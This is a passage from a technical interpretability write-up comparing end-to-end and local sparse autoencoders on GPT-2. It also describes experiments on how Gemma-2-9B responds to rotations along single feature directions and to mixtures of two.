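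Lee expected end-to-end SAEs to do best because their training directly targets the model's predictions. Braun and colleagues had strong evidence that this training helps preserve those predictions. At the same L0, for values between 50 and 300, both types of end-to-end SAE increased GPT-2's loss by less than 45% as much as local SAEs did. Giving the local SAEs larger dictionaries or more training data did not noticeably narrow the gap.

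The layer 6 SAEs below show the size of the difference. Braun and colleagues matched them first on L0 and then on loss. GPT-2's loss without an SAE was 3.139.

| SAE type | L0, matched on L0 | Loss increase | L0, matched on loss | Loss increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Local | 42.8 | 0.228 | 69.4 | 0.145 |
| e2e | 39.7 | 0.099 | 27.5 | 0.144 |
| e2e+ds | 36.8 | 0.124 | 36.8 | 0.125 |

At about the same loss, the local SAE needed two and a half times as many active features as the e2e SAE. Braun and colleagues inferred that local SAEs must learn some features that are not maximally important to the model's performance. They also found a direction with little functional importance that a local SAE reproduced faithfully and an e2e+ds SAE did not. But their tests on subject–verb agreement were inconclusive, so the advantage in overall loss did not clearly carry over to that task.

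Lee's comparison of individual features gave the opposite result. He chose SAEs with similar L0 values (30.9 for local, 27.5 for e2e and 31.4 for e2e+ds). The e2e features had the least effect on the output. Local features had more effect than e2e+ds features when the push was short, but the difference shrank as the push grew longer.

These findings can both be true. End-to-end training optimises a whole reconstruction, in which a few dozen features must together preserve the prediction. Lee added one absent feature to an otherwise intact activation, which end-to-end training never does. A feature could be useful alongside the others that normally accompany it but have little effect on its own.

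The result is still surprising because the training penalises feature strength. Each decoder direction has length 1, so a direction that changes the output more per unit of length can have the same effect at a lower strength, which reduces the penalty. In end-to-end training, the penalty should therefore favour such directions.

Matching on L0 probably favoured the local SAE. The e2e SAE in Lee's comparison had an L0 of 27.5, and according to the table, a local SAE with the same loss has an L0 of 69.4. Lee used a much sparser local SAE than that, and sparser SAEs have features with larger effects. Matching on loss should therefore reduce the local SAE's lead, and might reverse it. Lee acknowledged that equal L0 might be unfair because end-to-end SAEs explain more of the model's performance at a given L0, but he did not report a comparison matched on loss.

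### Why end-to-end features might have less effect

Lee and Heimersheim suggest that e2e features have less effect because they are more isotropic, meaning spread more evenly over all directions. They base this on Braun and colleagues' measurement of the cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. The local SAE's average was 0.166 higher than the e2e SAE's and 0.04 higher than the e2e+ds SAE's. Braun and colleagues take this as a sign that local SAEs more often split one feature into several similar ones.

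These averages are in the same order as the effects Lee found at short lengths, but nearest-neighbour similarity measures only how tightly a dictionary's features cluster, not whether they lie along directions in which activations vary. Features could be far apart and still all lie in the high-variance part of the space. A more direct test would measure the variance of real activations along each feature.

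Lee's post also conjectures that e2e SAEs lower KL by using regions outside the usual activation space. An e2e SAE can make large errors in directions that the model barely responds to, because these errors add little KL. This would fit the long flat stretch in the e2e error curves. Braun and colleagues also found that e2e SAEs reproduced the activations of later layers poorly, and that two e2e SAEs trained from different random starting points learned quite different features. Many dictionaries can apparently produce similar predictions through different computations in the network.

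Insensitive directions can explain harmless errors more easily than they can explain weak features. A feature that never affected the output would add to the sparsity penalty without lowering KL, so training should discard it. If the conjecture is right, e2e features may affect the output more when added to the SAE's own unusual reconstructions than when added to real activations. Pushing from SAE(x) as well as from x would test this. Lee was unsure how far the conjecture applies to e2e+ds SAEs, whose features were much more consistent across random starting points and more similar to local ones.

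For very small pushes, end-to-end features do not appear weaker. Olmo and colleagues measured how fast the loss changes along feature directions at layer 7 of GPT-2. They compared end-to-end SAEs with TopK SAEs, which are trained on reconstruction and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. They grouped features by similarity to their nearest neighbour and sampled 30 from each group. The average rate was 2% higher for end-to-end features in the least clustered group, 8% higher in the middle group and 45% higher in the most clustered group. These rates apply only at the start of a push, so they do not contradict Lee's results at lengths of 20 and above. However, they are evidence against the idea that end-to-end training generally selects insensitive directions.

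Averages can also hide how the effect is distributed among features. Olmo and colleagues compared TopK SAEs with their own gradient-aware SAEs, which choose active features partly by their estimated effect on the loss. At a push length of 50, the strongest features of both types had similar effects on the tokens they were associated with. The gradient-aware SAEs had a higher average mainly because fewer of their features had almost no effect. Lee's lower mean for e2e features could come from a larger share of features with almost no effect, or from a weaker effect across the whole dictionary.

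### Single features against mixtures of two

Lee's test ranks directions by how much they change the output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim instead compared single candidate features with mixtures of two in varying proportions. For each feature or mixture, they rotated an activation towards its direction while keeping the activation's length fixed, and recorded the angle at which the resulting change near the end of the model passed a threshold.

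They modelled the response to a perturbation v as

R(v) = F(Σ w_i |f_i · v|^p)

Here f_i · v is how much of the push is along candidate direction i, w_i is the model's sensitivity to that direction, and F converts the total into a change in output. The exponent p determines how the model responds to a push split between several directions.

Suppose the plateau ends at a push of a_1 along the first direction alone, or a_2 along the second alone. A mixture with components a and b then reaches the end of the plateau when

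(a/a_1)^p + (b/a_2)^p = 1

Each push is measured as the sine of the rotation angle. If p is 2, the boundary is an ellipse, which becomes a circle when each axis is scaled by its threshold. A mixture then needs exactly as large a push as either direction alone. If p is above 2, the scaled boundary bulges beyond this circle between the axes, so mixtures need a larger push. As p grows without limit, the boundary approaches a square, and the output changes only when the push along one direction reaches that direction's threshold.

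The theory's error correction requires an exponent p above 2. Two features at right angles can then both stand out from all their mixtures, and the same can hold for many more features than the space has dimensions. With an exponent of 2, a model equally sensitive to both features would be just as sensitive to every mixture of them. If it were more sensitive to one, some mixtures would have a larger effect than the weaker feature alone.

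Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim estimated p for several kinds of direction at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with about 9 billion parameters. Their SAE directions were the 33 most active features of a published SAE. Their contrastive directions were differences between average activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For the random-difference control, they averaged 30 differences between randomly paired activations. Averaging brings these directions closer to a normal distribution with the covariance of real activations, so they resemble Lee's cov-random mixtures.

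The size of the effect follows from the formula. If the two directions have the same threshold, an even mixture of total size s has s/√2 along each. Setting 2(s/(√2 a_1))^p equal to 1 gives

s/a_1 = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

The last column of the table applies this to the average exponent for each kind of direction.

| Direction | Average p | 95% confidence interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
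| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE feature | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| Random difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal component | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |

The effect for SAE features is small. If each of two features ended the plateau at a rotation of 30 degrees, an even mixture would end it at about 31.5 degrees, or 5% further. The largest possible increase, as the exponent p grows without limit, is 41%. But the interval for SAE features lies above the one for random differences. Principal components had an exponent close to 2, so high variance alone does not seem to produce the effect.

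Imperfect SAE features could partly explain why the exponent is low. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran the same test on a small artificial network whose true features they knew, and got exponents of 3 to 3.4. When they rotated the test directions to a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true features, the exponent fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. SAE features that only roughly match a model's own features could therefore produce a value like 2.28. The artificial network is very unlike a language model, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on its exact numbers.

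These results do not show that SAE features are more sensitive than Lee's baseline, because scaling each direction by its own threshold deliberately removes differences in absolute sensitivity. Two SAE features could both need larger pushes than a random direction and still have an exponent above 2, if their mixtures needed even larger pushes. Measured by KL, the most responsive directions changed the output up to about 70 times as much as the least responsive. Lee's averages keep these differences, which could easily hide a small advantage of single features over mixtures.

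Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used the most active SAE features, which may be unlike the random, inactive ones that Lee used. They worked at layer 2 of Gemma, much earlier in the network than Lee's layer 6 of GPT-2. They also removed the part of each direction that lay along the original activation, while Lee added the whole decoder direction. Their exponents stayed above 2 when they added the push directly or measured the output by KL, but they ran those checks only on contrastive directions. The evidence for SAE features comes from one SAE at one layer of one model.

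In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximised the exponent p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They tentatively concluded that an exponent above 2 is necessary for a direction to be a feature, but not sufficient.
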